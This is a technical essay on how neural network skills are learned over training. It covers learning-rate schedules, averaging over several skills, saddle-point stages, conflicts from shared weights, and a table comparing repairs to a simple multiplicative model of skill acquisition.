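Liu and colleagues used a typical schedule for a GPT-2 model. The learning rate rose to 0.0006 over 2,000 steps, then fell along a cosine to 0.000013 at step 10,000. The table shows results under this schedule for two multiplicative skills that start at 1% of their targets.

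| | Common skill | Skill 6.8 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint at a constant peak rate | 500 | 3,400 |
| Midpoint under the schedule | 1,410 | 4,610 |
| Width under the schedule | 700 | 5,850 |
| Width divided by midpoint | 0.49 | 1.27 |

At a constant rate, the last row would be 0.96 for both skills. The schedule also reduces the ratio of their learning times from 6.8 to 3.3, so a plot of log time against log frequency would have a slope of about −0.62 instead of −1. In raw steps, both the frequency and width predictions would therefore seem to fail, although the multiplicative model is exactly right in this example.

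The curves for late tokens in real runs were, if anything, narrower than predicted. Learning-rate decay stretches late curves, so the schedule can't explain that departure. Plotting against H(t) may also not fully correct for the schedule, because a high rate makes a network bounce around what it has already learned. Liu and colleagues found that the wasted share N₀ in their simulations shrank as the learning rate fell. Lowering the rate could therefore help a rare skill more than we would predict from H(t).

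### Several skills behind one measurement

Averaging skills learned at different times stretches logistic curves just as it stretches instant jumps. For example, if three equally weighted skills have midpoints at steps 5,000, 15,000 and 45,000, their average rises from 10% to 90% between about step 3,800 and step 53,300. That is a 14-fold increase in training, compared with 2.8-fold for each skill alone. With more skills between these midpoints, the average would rise gradually instead of in separate stages. Nam and colleagues' parity networks finish learning slowly for the same reason on a smaller scale, with hidden units in place of skills.

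The same reasoning can be used to infer the spread among individual facts from a gradual average. The slow rise in recall of Lu and Zhang's fictional biographies could occur if the number of encounters needed to learn each fact followed a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, with the middle two thirds of the facts needing between about 8 and 120. That is a wide range for invented facts of similar form, and the only evidence for it is the average itself.

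### Stages without separate skills

Unlike the parity puzzle, ordinary text doesn't come with a list of skills. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows how a network can learn in stages even without such a list. It explains the stages using saddle points, where the gradient is zero but moving in some direction would still lower the loss. Learning slows when the network passes near a saddle point, producing a plateau in the loss.

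A wide network contains the solutions of narrower ones. If a network with one hidden unit (a neuron, convolutional filter or attention head) is at its best weights, a network with two units can compute the same function by leaving the second unit at zero or making it a copy of the first. The gradient is zero there too, but the wider network could reach a lower loss, so the point is usually a saddle. Identical units also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the wide network continues to behave like a narrow one. Training then moves from a solution that needs one unit to one that needs two, and so on.

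In two-layer linear networks, one unit's worth of structure grows before the next because the network's representation of each correlation between inputs and outputs grows exponentially, at a rate set by the strength of that correlation in the data. If the weights start at a scale ε, then when the strongest pattern reaches full size, a pattern with relative strength s has a size of the order of ε^(1 − s). For ε = 0.001, that is about 3% of full size for a pattern half as strong, but 87% for one 98% as strong. Patterns of nearly equal strength therefore grow together, so this mechanism can't separate thousands of similarly common skills any better than frequency can.

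Zhang and colleagues argue that in networks that are quadratic in their first-layer weights, including a simplified form of attention, the stages separate because the random starting weights let one unit outgrow the rest. They describe this part of their argument as heuristic, and it covers small two-layer networks, not language models. If this is the cause, the timing of the stages should vary with the random seed. Chang and colleagues' token curves had their peaks and dips at similar points in every run, which suggests that the data is the main cause of the separation in their models.

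A new unit can support many skills, so skills of different frequencies could start improving at the same time. This would explain the plateau before factual recall, which ended for both rarely and frequently mentioned people once the model had formed the necessary attention circuits.

Sharing weights can also make a skill decline. Liu and colleagues simulated up to 100 tasks in a space of ten weights, where progress on one task helps or hurts others. Suppose one skill appears in 5% of the examples and another in 95%, and the two conflict slightly, with an overlap of −0.1. In their resource model, the push on the rare skill starts at 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.95, or −0.045. The rare skill gets worse until the network has learned about half of the common one, then improves. This produces the U-shaped curves found in grammar, with each dip ending when the network has made enough progress on a particular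 other skill.

### What each repair costs

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in their position paper *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* that models as simple as the multiplicative one are worth keeping, even when many of their assumptions fail. They think researchers should try to explain a puzzling result using networks without nonlinear activations before attributing it to those activations or the data, just as physicists study idealized pendulums before adding friction. Such networks are often solvable, yet their learning dynamics are still nonlinear.

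Nam and colleagues' best example is grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it can answer new questions. Researchers first linked it to peculiarities of arithmetic puzzles. In a solvable linear model, the size of the initial weights relative to the target determines how the network learns. Earlier experiments had shown that reducing this ratio also removes the delay in real networks. Nam and colleagues accept that some phenomena may need nonlinear activations, and suggest adding them as a small correction to a solved model.

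This supports starting with the multiplicative model, but it doesn't support the model's six predictions for language. The skills are independent because the chosen skill functions never overlap, not because layers multiply each other. The repairs differ in how much new information they need and how easily an experiment could refute them.

| Repair | Information it needs | Result that would count against it |
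|---|---|---|
| Accumulated learning rate | The published schedule | Runs with different schedules fail to line up on the new axis |
| Cross-entropy | How certain each answer is | Near-certain tokens have no longer tail than ambiguous ones |
| Prerequisites | Which skill needs which | Removing practice on A leaves B's takeoff unchanged |
| Competition under Adam | The wasted share N₀ | Plain gradient descent gives the same slope against frequency |
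| Shared units | Which skills use a unit | Skills that use the same unit take off at unrelated times |
| A mixture of skills | The spread of midpoints | Single items rise as gradually as their average |

The first two repairs add no adjustable numbers and belong in any fit. N₀ is adjustable, but a researcher can measure it once and reuse it. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the same value worked when the number of tasks rose from 10 to 100 or the frequencies fell more steeply. Researchers can test for prerequisites and shared units only if they name them before looking at the curves, as they could for induction heads.

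In the control run with four unrelated bits, a fixed frequency of 0.0045 for the task matched the curve for only the first 2,000 steps, so Liu and colleagues raised it by hand to 0.08 from then on. They give a plausible reason, that gradients on a parity task grow once the network gets near the solution. But the task's actual frequency never changed, and they took the new value from the curve itself, so the adjustment doesn't explain the curve.
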